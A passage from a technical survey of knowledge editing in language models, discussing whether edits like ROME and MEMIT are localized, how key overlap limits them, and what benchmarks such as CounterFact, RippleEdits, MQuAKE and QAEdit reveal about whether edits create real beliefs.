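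A successful edit at one location is also unreliable evidence that the belief is stored there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, developed a way to find the best possible edit to a model's internal representations at a given location. In their example, which concerns a behaviour rather than a single fact, the best edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the full model.

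### Compact names, distributed facts

Recent studies disagree about how concentrated a model's knowledge is, partly because they look for different things.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that a model needs to recall one fact. With the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they replaced the activations for Merkel's name with activations for Bill Gates in as many layers as they could without changing the model's answer, "German". The remaining layers formed a path, and replacing any of them as well would change the answer. The paths averaged about six steps in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial word vectors as a step, and they often skipped layers. For over 80% of facts, a second search found a different path that also worked, usually a longer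 one through deeper layers.

This may explain the mismatch. Perhaps an edit succeeds because it changes a stage that the computation has to pass through, whether or not the knowledge is stored there. Hochman and colleagues say they don't know whether the model uses the second path when nobody interferes with it.

The same fact may also depend on different weights when the question changes form. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) compared formats such as open questions, multiple choice and judging a statement true or false. For each fact and format, the study searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads that the model needed to answer. When the open model OLMo-2-7B was tested on facts about official languages, switching off the set for one format cut accuracy by 29% to 89% on that format, but by at most 8% on the others.

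Elhelo and colleagues then let models reason step by step before answering. For facts about landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, switching off a format's own set of weights cut the accuracy of direct answers by 20% to 72%, but the accuracy of reasoned answers by only 12% to 30%. When reasoning, the model apparently reached the fact through weights that served other formats. The researchers didn't edit any facts, but they warn that an edit aimed at one format may leave the old answer intact in other formats or recoverable through reasoning.

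The best evidence for compact storage concerns names. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched Qwen2.5-7B for single neurons that respond consistently to one well-known person or place. For 131 of 200 names, suppressing the neuron selectively impaired the model's recall of facts about that person or place. In another test, they replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the neuron for the missing name. The right answer was then among the model's five most probable next tokens for 63.3% of 109 questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated a neuron for someone or something else. The effects were weaker in the six other models they tested.

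These findings are compatible if a model uses only a few neurons to recognise whom a name refers to and then works out each fact about that person over many layers. Changing the neuron for Barack Obama would then affect everything the model recalls about him, not just one belief.

A defender of local editing can drop the premise that a belief is stored in one place and choose the layer to edit by trial and error, since high efficacy scores don't depend on that premise. But without it, there is less reason to think that an edit has replaced the old belief everywhere the model uses it.

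For moral propositions, the location problem could be better or worse. Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, built a small model in which a moral trade-off does have a known location. The model reads about two workshops that a community group could run, estimates how many people each would help, and identifies any promise to hold it. It then scores each workshop as

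n + w

where n is the number of people helped and w is a weight for the commitment. Training set w to about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge. Ji changed these weights to 2.5 and 4.5, so that three more people should outweigh a promise and five more a pledge. The edited model then chose the larger workshop in 100% of the ordinary conflicts where it should have, up from 8.3%, and in 83.3% of the formal ones, up from zero. It kept commitments as often as before when the difference in numbers was smaller. The remaining errors in the formal conflicts came from misread numbers.

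So a local edit can change a moral priority if the model stores that priority in one place. Ji leaves open whether anyone can find such a place in an ordinary language model. If even facts about landmarks depend on the format of the question, "promises matter more" probably isn't stored in one place for essays, multiple-choice dilemmas and office work, but this is a guess that extrapolates from facts to values.

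### The key dilemma

Even in the right layer, an edit spills over to inputs with similar keys. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, turn this into an argument against using the model's own keys:

1. The edit changes the output for any input in proportion to the overlap between that input's key and the edited key k*.
2. For every wording of the edited fact, the overlap must be large enough to overturn the old answer.
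3. For every other fact, the overlap must be small enough to leave the answer alone.
4. In real models, keys for the same subject often overlap too little, and keys for different subjects too much.

They measure overlap as β = kᵀC⁻¹k*, which they call whitened similarity. Dividing β by its value for k* itself gives the share s in ROME's update. The second and third premises then become two bounds:

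β for rewordings ≥ (ε₁ + ε₂) / (‖(w_new − w_old)ᵀA‖ × ‖v*‖)

|β| for other facts ≤ ε₃ / (max‖w − w_new‖ × ‖A‖ × ‖v*‖)

- ε₁ is the old answer's lead over the new one before the edit, in logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities).
- ε₂ is the lead we want the new answer to have afterwards.
- ε₃ is the lead that the correct answer to an unrelated question has over the new answer.
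- w_new and w_old are the output vectors for the two answers, and the maximum is over the output vectors w of all possible answers.
- A is the matrix through which attention passes on the edited layer's output.

Both bounds have the length of v*, the new value vector, in the denominator. A longer v* lowers the first bound, so the edit can reach more distant rewordings, but it also lowers the second, so more unrelated facts are at risk. Changing the size of the edit therefore can't resolve the conflict.

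In the two-dimensional example, the key (0.6, 0.8) got 60% of the change. Suppose this key comes from a reworded question about the Eiffel Tower, where "Paris" leads "Rome" by 2 logits (about seven times the probability), and we want "Rome" to lead by 1. The edit must move the reworded question by 3 logits, so it has to move the original prompt by 5. Now suppose a question about the Louvre also has a 60% overlap with the original prompt, and "Paris" leads by 2 there as well. The edit moves that question by 3 logits too, so the model puts the Louvre in Rome. An edit small enough to keep the Louvre in Paris would also leave "Paris" as the answer to the reworded question. If the Louvre question's overlap were only 20%, it would move by 1 logit and its answer would stay the same.

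The derivation makes the big simplifying assumption that a single attention layer connects the edited layer to the output. Under this assumption, a rewording that doesn't meet the first bound can't produce the new answer. However, the model may still correctly recall an unrelated fact that exceeds the second bound, because the edit might not push it towards a wrong answer about that fact. The fourth premise therefore has to be based on measurements.

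Yan and colleagues measured the overlap between keys in Llama 2 7B. When they replaced a subject's name with a synonym, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", the overlap generally fell from 1 to below 0.4. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text in front left it between 0.2 and 0.9. They then searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated keys that resembled those of CounterFact subjects. The key for Michael Jordan was close to one for Kobe Bryant, and the key for the BMW Z3 was close to one for the Toyota Celica. They report the two kinds of overlap on different scales, so it is hard to tell how often the same edit has both problems. ROME's results do fit the premise about rewordings. Its edits succeeded on 100% of the original prompts but only about 62% of those that used another name for the subject.

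Their remedy is the Robust Edit Pathway (REP), a small network that adjusts keys before they reach the edited matrix:

new key = k + gate(k) × projection(k)

The gate controls whether the module intervenes on each token, and the projection moves the key towards k*. Yan and colleagues train the module on different names and contexts for the edited subject, rewarding overlap with k* and penalizing any movement of k*. On names not seen in training, ROME's success rate rose from 62.6% to 75.5%, while specificity fell only from 96.1% to 94.6%.

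REP reduced specificity more in another model, Qwen2 7B. It raised the success of EMMET edits on unseen names from 70.5% to 89.2%, but lowered specificity from 92.5% to 76.4%. This trade-off now depends partly on how well the gate identifies inputs about the edited subject. Yan and colleagues tested only one edit at a time. REP also loses some of the appeal of a local edit, because each new belief needs extra trained parameters.

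Yona and colleagues found that the neuron for Barack Obama was the same for most misspellings and variants of his name, and they saw similar stability with acronyms and other languages. A model may therefore contain steadier keys than the ones editing methods now use. These would help with rewordings, but not with separating one fact about Obama from another.

A moral proposition probably makes both bounds harder to meet. People can list other names for Slovenia, but the office assistant with a noon deadline may never see the word "promise", and the word can also appear in a programmer's question about JavaScript, where it has an unrelated meaning. To train something like REP for this, a developer would need a broad collection of situations that involve promises, so the training would begin to resemble ordinary finetuning. This is an inference, because Yan and colleagues measured keys only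 for named subjects.

### What else the model should believe

Even if an editor could reach exactly the right inputs, someone would still have to specify what the model should answer. Hase and colleagues argue in their 2024 critique that an edit request leaves this open, because what a rational agent should conclude from new information depends on its other beliefs and on how good the evidence is. A request such as "The Space Needle is in" → "London" includes neither, so it doesn't determine which other answers should change.

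They list twelve problems, some of which concern whether language models have beliefs to revise at all. Several others are about what a correct revision would be:

- **Background beliefs.** Two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Seeing a green apple slightly supports "all ravens are black", because the claim is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". How much support it gives depends on how many unseen objects the agent thinks there are.
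- **Extreme edits.** A developer may want to test whether a model accepts even a radical change, such as that the moon is made of cheese. But did the Apollo astronauts then bring back cheese and report it as rock? Nobody knows what the right answers would be.
- **Missing context.** The request doesn't say who made the claim or why anyone should trust it, although we may want a model to doubt some sources.
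- **Uncertain consequences.** If a newly discovered animal turns out to be a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but even experts may disagree about by how much.
- **Degrees of belief.** A model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 80%, or by writing "I am 80% sure". An edit to one may not change the other.

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world so that their test would have definite answers. They took people, places and relations from the database Wikidata and made some properties depend on others, so that where someone studied affects their likely occupation. They then generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world and used them to train a small language model with 83 million weights. The model memorized over 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

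They then compared it with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which starts from the same sentences and updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory. The reasoner counts how often each statement occurs and computes a person's likely occupation as

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

where the sum runs over all schools the person might have attended. Suppose an edit makes the reasoner 95% sure that someone attended a school where 60% of graduates become politicians. The probability that this person is a politician is then at least 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%.

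The researchers edited the language model with a rank-one LoRA update to its feed-forward layers, a method that other studies had found competitive with ROME. One edit changed the model's answer about where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied. Given the same change, the reasoner's most likely occupation for her went from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model didn't make this inference. Across all the edits that should have changed a dependent answer like this one, the language model matched the reasoner on 100% of the edited prompts and 1% of the dependent ones. Answers about other people hardly changed.

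The model did poorly on logic even before the edits. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation were off by 0.22 on average, and editing barely changed this. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better and that other Bayesian models would be reasonable too. Still, the correct consequences were known in this world, so an unclear request can't explain the 1% score. Outside it, an edited model may fail to draw consequences, and evaluators may have the separate problem of not knowing which ones it should have drawn.

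Underspecification also occurs outside local edits. A person who reads only that the Space Needle is in London doesn't learn who moved it or when. A longer text could include these details, but the prompt-and-answer format of most editing methods has no room for them.

Hase and colleagues hope that editing will eventually extend to beliefs about moral values and worthy goals. An ideal reasoner would be much harder to build for these beliefs, because no database records how often a promise outweighs a benefit. "Keeping a promise matters more than helping more people" leaves unclear how many more people, and whether a casual promise counts as much as a signed contract. Evaluators can sometimes wait for better evidence about a fact, but they may agree on all the evidence and still want different consequences to follow from a value.

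Another experiment by Ji shows how this can mislead an evaluator. In a small classifier, Ji replaced the weights that select the question "Which option should the group choose?" with those that select "Which option helps more people?". The edited model was simply answering a different question, but its results looked like a clean change of priorities because it chose the larger workshop in every test conflict and still answered all the factual questions correctly. A developer might have wanted promises to give way only when at least three more people would benefit. Before the edit, the model kept 100% of the promises it should have kept by that standard, and afterwards it kept none.

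Ji's model with adjustable commitment weights avoids this ambiguity because its edit consists of two numbers, which determine the right choice in almost every test case. A developer editing an ordinary language model could also make the request clearer by listing many cases with the wanted answer to each, but would then have to work out by hand the consequences that the model was supposed to infer from a single sentence.

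## Benchmark tests of rewordings, nearby facts and consequences

Editing benchmarks specify the correct answers in advance. This is easy when a question rewords the edited fact or is unrelated to it, and harder when the answer should follow from the edit. All the benchmarks in this section test edits to facts.

### zsRE and CounterFact

Most editing papers report scores on two collections of facts. The older one, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), began in 2017 as a question-answering dataset, and editing researchers later adapted it. Each item has a question with a new answer, a rewording of that question, and an unrelated question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, use example questions that fit together, with an added rewording, into an item of this kind:

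- **Edit:** "Where does Watts Humphrey work?" The answer changes from "Illinois Institute of Technology" to "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".
- **Rewording:** "Which institution employs Watts Humphrey?" The model should give the same new answer.
- **Unrelated fact:** "Who played Desmond Doss' father in Hacksaw Ridge?" The answer should still be "Hugo Weaving".

An edit succeeds on a question, or on a rewording of it, only if the new answer is the model's most probable one. Specificity is the model's accuracy on unrelated questions. Many later papers score answers token by token, giving the model the first part of the correct answer and checking whether it ranks the next correct token first. A model can then get credit for writing "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts" even if it has learned nothing about the person in the question.

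For CounterFact, Meng and colleagues chose false answers that start out less probable than the true ones, which makes the edits harder. Each item has one edit, two rewordings, about ten prompts on neighbouring subjects that share the old answer, and some prompts for open-ended text. One of the edits turns the physicist Pierre Curie into a medical man:

| Part of the item | Prompt | Wanted result |
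|---|---|---|
| Edit | "Pierre Curie's area of work is" | "medicine" is more probable than "physics" |
| Rewording | "Pierre Curie's expertise is in the field of" | "medicine" is more probable than "physics" |
| Neighbour | "Robert Millikan's area of work is" | "physics" is more probable than "medicine" |
| Open-ended text | "Pierre Curie often collaborated with" | Text that resembles Wikipedia articles about people in medicine |

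After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie often collaborated with "the physician Joseph Lister" and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The text fits the edit, but the model made up the details.

The two benchmarks give very different measurements of side effects. In the original 2022 tests on GPT-2 XL, ordinary finetuning of one layer left zsRE specificity almost unchanged (23.2%, compared with 24.2% before editing), but cut CounterFact specificity from 78.1% to 40.4%. All seven editors in the zsRE test scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on specificity. zsRE measures specificity with random unrelated questions, which are apparently too distant from the edited fact to reveal much damage.

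With one edit at a time, ROME's efficacy on zsRE was 99.8% in 2022, about as high as on CounterFact. Newer tests make many edits to the same model. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu and colleagues report these results for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits, with efficacy, generalization and specificity in that order:

| Editor | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 6.7 / 10.0 / 90.0 | 39.5 / 38.3 / 32.0 |
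| ROME | 75.1 / 70.6 / 45.2 | 1.5 / 1.6 / 0.2 |
| MEMIT | 94.3 / 90.3 / 70.1 | 92.9 / 90.0 / 32.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.6 / 91.8 / 77.2 | 93.7 / 90.4 / 32.8 |
| AlphaEdit with their added constraint | 98.8 / 90.4 / 80.0 | 94.5 / 90.7 / 33.3 |

The best editors therefore come close to solving the tests of the edited prompt and its rewordings, even after many edits. Specificity scores are harder to interpret because, on zsRE, three of these editors seem to have improved the model's answers to questions unrelated to the edits.

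### Can specificity scores tell editors apart?

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested an unedited Llama 3 8B on 2,000 of the unrelated zsRE questions. They used another language model to grade its answers, and only 33% were graded as agreeing with the dataset's. On that third, Llama still scored just 0.5% when every token of the dataset's answer had to rank first, since a model may well output "MIT" where the dataset has the full name. On the other two thirds, which Llama had answered incorrectly, it got 37.6% of the tokens right, presumably because the start of an answer often makes the rest predictable. Much of the zsRE specificity score therefore doesn't reflect knowledge that an edit could damage.

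CounterFact has a different weakness in that it only detects a shift towards one particular wrong answer. If an edit about Curie made the model describe Millikan as a cook, "physics" could still be more probable than "medicine", and the item would count as a success.

The researchers propose comparing the edited model with the original instead. Their simplest measure, top-1 agreement, is the share of questions for which the most probable next token is the same before and after editing. They tested it by lowering λ, the weight that MEMIT gives to old associations, from 1.5 million to 150. This should make edits disturb old associations much more. Top-1 agreement on CounterFact questions fell from 95.4% to 74.1%, while the usual specificity score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%.

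They then compared ten editors. RLEdit seemed to do little harm on zsRE, where token accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 38.6% to 36.7%, but it changed the most probable next token for over 98% of those questions. The researchers also ranked the editors on both datasets. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.98 for efficacy and 0.97 for top-1 agreement, but −0.09 for the usual specificity scores.

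That last comparison is a little unfair, since the usual score measures token accuracy on zsRE and compares two answers on CounterFact. Top-1 agreement may also be too strict, because it only covers the first token after the question. A model that used to begin "The actor was Hugo Weaving" and now begins "Hugo Weaving" counts as changed even though it has forgotten nothing. Even so, small differences in the usual specificity scores are poor evidence that one editor preserves more knowledge than another.

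*Beyond Local Edits* adds noise to the vectors of the edited prompts and compares the model's final internal state before and after editing. AlphaEdit had 99.6% efficacy on CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, but the average similarity between the two states was 67.7 out of 100. Some of this change may be desirable, because a slightly noisy version of an edited prompt is much like a rewording of it.

### Correcting mistakes that the model really makes

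Efficacy scores can also mislead if the model already answered correctly before the edit. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that an unedited Llama 2 7B answered 37% to 61% of the questions correctly on three common benchmarks, including zsRE. An editor that reaches 97% on such a benchmark has corrected fewer mistakes than the score suggests.

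The HalluEditBench benchmark starts from about 143,000 facts in Wikidata. The researchers removed questions with several right answers, asked three models the rest, and kept for each model only the questions it got wrong. Efficacy before editing is therefore 0%. For example, a model with outdated knowledge answers "Who is the Chief Scientist of OpenAI?" with "Ilya Sutskever", and after editing it should answer "Jakub Pachocki".

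Some editing methods did much worse under these conditions. A finetuning method called FT-M had scored between 99.98% and 100% on the three older benchmarks, but corrected only about 60% of the mistakes in Llama 2 7B and in a Mistral model. MEMIT's scores dropped similarly. The two most effective methods, GRACE and in-context editing, did not change the model's weights. GRACE stores corrections in an external codebook, and in-context editing states the new fact in the prompt.

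GRACE had nearly the best efficacy of all the methods, but it made the models worse at reworded, reversed, yes-or-no and multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The unedited models had answered some of these versions correctly, so a wrong answer to one wording doesn't prove that a model held a false belief. The model may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it.

HalluEditBench also has an unusual specificity test, which uses questions about other facts on the same subject, such as who OpenAI's CEO is after an edit to a different fact about OpenAI. On Llama 3 8B and the Mistral model, every method except FT-M and in-context editing left fewer than 40% of these answers unchanged. This fits how ROME works, since its new value vector replaces everything the edited layer contributes about the subject. CounterFact's neighbour prompts can't detect this damage because they concern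 other subjects.

### Six kinds of consequence

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits to test whether an edit also changes the facts that depend on it. They use relations with clear logical rules, so that a computer can work out the right answers from Wikidata. One example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

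| Kind of test | What the edited model should hold |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe, since the relation works both ways |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name, has Carminowe as a sibling |
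| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same person as before |

The benchmark has 2,000 edits that add recent facts, 1,000 false edits about random subjects and 1,000 false edits about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded on the edited prompt, and used only test questions whose underlying facts the model could recall before the edit. For example, the preservation test leaves out a question about Tyka Nelson if the model couldn't recall the facts about her beforehand.

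Average scores for ROME, MEMIT and MEND ranged from 38% to 66% across models and subsets. The methods scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting but did poorly on most other consequences. Averaged over the three subsets on GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalization and just under 38% on each kind of compositionality. Popular subjects were particularly difficult. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization with random subjects and 5.5% with popular ones, perhaps because a model stores many more facts that depend on a popular subject.

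The researchers compared these editors with a prompt that began "Imagine that", stated the new fact, and then asked the question. With this prompt, the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model scored 29 points higher on average than after a ROME edit. GPT-3, whose weights the researchers couldn't edit, averaged between 78% and 90% with the prompt.

Stating the fact in the prompt wouldn't have helped so much if models were simply unable to work out its consequences. The editing method must be responsible for much of the failure when an edit doesn't spread. But it doesn't explain all of the failure, because even with the fact in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered only 31% of the logical generalization questions about popular subjects. It often declined to answer them or wrote that the answer was unknown.

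Edits that failed to spread correctly usually still changed the model's answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each combination of method and model, and the model still gave its old answer in at most 32% of each set. After ROME edits to LLaMA, the model gave its old answer in 20.5% of failures, no real answer in 45%, and a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%.

Newer editors have not closed the gap. *SUIT* (2025) compared AlphaEdit and a new editor, also called SUIT, with the older MEMIT on 100 single edits about popular subjects:

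| Editor | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 18.8% | 25.6% | 0% | 22.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 21.0% | 48.2% | 0% | 59.7% |
| SUIT | 25.7% | 49.7% | 0% | 50.0% |

AlphaEdit and SUIT both scored 100% on aliases and preservation, so their weakness is with consequences that require an inference. The test is small, and three scores of zero might mean that few suitable questions were left.

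### Questions that need several facts

MQuAKE, which Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, built around the same time, concentrates on questions that link two to four facts. One of them is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" An unedited model can answer it in three steps:

1. Andrew Stanton created WALL-E.
2. Stanton's employer is Pixar.
3. Pixar has its headquarters in Emeryville.

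The researchers then make two false edits, so that James Watt created WALL-E and the University of Glasgow has its headquarters in Beijing. The steps are now:

1. James Watt created WALL-E (edited).
2. Watt's employer was the University of Glasgow (not edited).
3. The University of Glasgow has its headquarters in Beijing (edited).

The right answer is "Beijing". A model that used only the first edit would output "Glasgow", and one that used only the second would still output "Emeryville". Each item has three wordings of the question, and the model passes if it gets any of them right.

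Zhong and colleagues chose facts that GPT-J could recall one at a time. They edited the facts for each item separately and also tried a prompt that encouraged step-by-step reasoning:

| Editor (GPT-J) | Edited facts recalled | Items with every single fact recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop questions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
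| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The fall from 96.2% to 7.0% for MEMIT overstates the damage, because the unedited model knew every fact but answered only 40.5% of the multi-hop questions. The drop from 40.5% to 7.0% is a fairer measure, and it is still large. It may even slightly understate the damage, since a model can memorize the answer to a common multi-hop question without linking any facts.

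The key vectors described in earlier sections may explain the drop. ROME and MEMIT attach the edit about the headquarters to the name "University of Glasgow", but that name isn't in the question. The model has to reach the fact through WALL-E and Watt, and the vector it has by then may not resemble the edited key. When the model reasons in writing, it can write the name and so trigger the edit. This would explain why reasoning helped ROME, and why AlphaEdit scored zero on the RippleEdits questions that describe Prince without naming him. But ROME scored almost 38% on such questions with GPT-2 XL, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

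The researchers' own method, MeLLo, keeps the edited facts in an external memory. The model splits each question into smaller ones, drafts an answer to each, and checks that draft against the memory before moving to the next. MeLLo did far better than the methods that edit the model's weights, but it doesn't write the new facts into the model itself.

Later work with other questions agrees with the original MQuAKE results. Huang and colleagues found that weight editing mostly lowered models' scores on HalluEditBench's questions of two to six steps, while stating the fact in the prompt helped slightly. In 2026, researchers were still looking for the cause of the poor results on MQuAKE. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates two-step questions in which the edited fact comes first from those in which it comes second, and tries ROME edits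 at different layers and repeated edits of the same fact. It is unclear whether the strongest new weight editors would do much better on MQuAKE, but their RippleEdits scores give little reason to expect it.

### Several facts about one subject

If an editing method can't make the consequences of an edit follow, a developer could try to write them in one by one. Many of these extra edits would concern the same subject. CounterFact hardly tests this, because it averages only 1.1 edits per subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced S2RKE, a benchmark with an average of 4.9 related facts for each of 4,503 subjects. For instance, one edit might move the basketball player LeBron James from the Lakers to the Warriors, and another might make him a citizen of England.

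ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, all did much worse when the edits shared a subject than when each had a different one. The first edit in a sequence also scored much lower if the last one was about the same subject. Finetuning, MEND and a method that changes individual neurons showed little difference, but they were less effective to begin with.

This happens because these methods compute the key from the subject's name alone. Duan and colleagues found that the keys for two facts about the same subject are nearly identical. In ROME's update, the share s of the second edit that applies to the first key is then close to 1. If the edits have the value vectors v₁ and v₂, the layer returns v₁ after the first edit and v₂ after the second. The model still treats James as English only if v₂ also carries that information, and the search for v₂ does not require this.

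Making both edits at once doesn't solve the problem. MEMIT would look for a matrix W′ that minimizes

‖W′k − v₁‖² + ‖W′k − v₂‖²

and if we leave out the term for old knowledge, the best it can do is W′k = (v₁ + v₂)/2, halfway between the two targets. In their experiments with MEMIT, sharing a subject lowered the success of the first edit in batches as well as in sequences.

This would be a serious obstacle for propositions about values. "Keeping a promise" might need one edit for how it compares with helping more people, another for how it compares with avoiding harm, and more for the exceptions. All these edits would use nearly the same key.

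### Edits that spread to the wrong places

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *KnowledgeSmith* that edits often spread too far, in contrast to the failures on RippleEdits and MQuAKE, where edits didn't spread far enough. The researchers arranged facts in biology, economics, history and physics into hierarchies, with broad questions at the top ("What is the DNA double helix?") and details at the bottom ("When was the double helix discovered?"). They changed facts at each level in 13 models with between 1 billion and 123 billion weights, and tested related facts with multiple-choice questions. They made the changes with AlphaEdit and with an unlearning method, which trains a model to drop a piece of knowledge and, in this study, also to replace it.

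Editing tended to change related answers that should have stayed the same, while unlearning often failed to change answers that it should have. On open-ended questions, 35% of the failures after editing involved changes that spread too far and 30% involved contradictions, compared with 15% and 12% after unlearning. The most common failure after unlearning was that old knowledge remained (35%, compared with 20% after editing). Models sometimes gave the new fact when asked directly but the old one when the question was reversed.

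The paper's detailed results are less reliable. It is inconsistent about whether edits spread too far mainly from the top of the hierarchy or from the bottom. Many of its accuracy scores are also between 15% and 35% on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%, so small differences between levels or subjects mean little.

The main finding does agree with the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined, where the model mostly made new errors rather than repeating its old answers. An edit seems to disrupt what the model knows about the subject without updating it as logic requires. For an alignment tool, an edit that changed only the target fact would be a better failure, because a developer could at least predict it.

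### What a high score says about belief

| High score on | Supports | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (zsRE, CounterFact) | The model prefers the new answer for the edited prompt | Whether the new answer appears anywhere else |
| Efficacy (HalluEditBench) | The edit corrected an answer that was wrong before | Whether the model lacked the knowledge or only failed to retrieve it |
| Generalization | The change isn't tied to one wording | Whether it survives in formats that the test leaves out |
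| Specificity | The edit avoided the particular errors that the test checks for | Whether other knowledge changed, including other facts about the subject |
| S2RKE | The model can hold several new facts about one subject | Whether it combines them |
| RippleEdits | The model applies simple rules to the new fact | Consequences that are only probable, or more than two steps away |
| MQuAKE | The model can use the new fact as one step in answering a question | Whether it would use the fact unprompted |

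KnowledgeSmith does not give a single overall score, but a low rate of contradictions on its questions would be evidence of coherence, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as one of the marks of belief.

RippleEdits and MQuAKE come closest to testing belief, because they require the model to use the edited fact and not just repeat it. Weight editors do badly on both, which is good evidence that their edits usually don't create beliefs. A high score would be weaker evidence that an edit did create one, because people can work out what follows from a supposition they know to be false, and the best method on RippleEdits was a prompt that told the model to imagine that the edited fact was true.

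## Stricter tests of whether the edited fact was learned

A model can pass a benchmark for the edited fact and still fail harder questions about the same fact. Researchers have tested edited models by letting them write their whole answer unaided, negating the question, offering the old answer as an alternative, arguing with the model, and removing some of the edited weights. All the experiments in this section edit facts.

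### When the test supplies part of the answer

The token-by-token scoring common in editing papers uses teacher forcing, a procedure borrowed from training. Before the model predicts each token, the tester replaces its earlier tokens with the correct ones.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, use the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?", whose answer is "Horacio Coppola". Suppose the answer has four tokens, and that an edited model would still begin its answer with "Carlos":

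| Text the model receives | Model's next token | Correct token | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | "Carlos" | "Hor" | Wrong |
| The question and "Hor" | "acio" | "acio" | Right |
| The question and "Horacio" | "Copp" | "Copp" | Right |
| The question and "Horacio Copp" | "ola" | "ola" | Right |

The model scores 75%, although it would have named the wrong man without help. The test also stops after the fourth token, where the correct answer ends, so it doesn't check what the model would have written next.

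To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. They used six methods to make single edits to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and tested each model only on questions it had got wrong before editing. They graded every edit the usual way, with teacher forcing. They also graded it by putting a task instruction before the question, letting the model write until it stopped by itself, and having another language model judge the answer.

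Average success on QAEdit fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. It fell similarly on the older benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so most of the drop on QAEdit comes from the grading rather than harder questions.

The stricter grading differs from the usual one in four ways. With 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3 8B, Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each difference. In this table, every row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

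| Grading | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual grading, with the question alone | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| An instruction comes before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

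Removing teacher forcing lowered the scores of ROME, MEMIT and the finetuning method FT-M by between 8 and 14 points. Letting the model decide when to stop lowered them more, by between 17 and 23 points. GRACE and WISE, which store edits in added memory modules, did much worse. GRACE lost most of its success when an instruction came before the question.

A model that fails to stop after giving its answer may still have learned the edited fact. After one edit, a model answered "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and kept repeating the name. That answer is useless in a product, but the model did retrieve the right person. For the end of April Fools' Day, another model gave "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which is harder to count as knowledge. The final scores therefore measure how often an edit produces a usable answer, and they probably underestimate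 how often the model associates the new answer with the question.

### A thousand edits in a row

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits to each model, one after another, and then tested all the edits. With the stricter grading, ROME and MEMIT had at most 0.2% success in any model, and MEND had none. Success averaged 9.3% across all methods. FT-M did best, with 53.1% on Llama 2, 45.4% on Mistral and 22.9% on Llama 3, but the models it edited gave few correct answers to unrelated questions.

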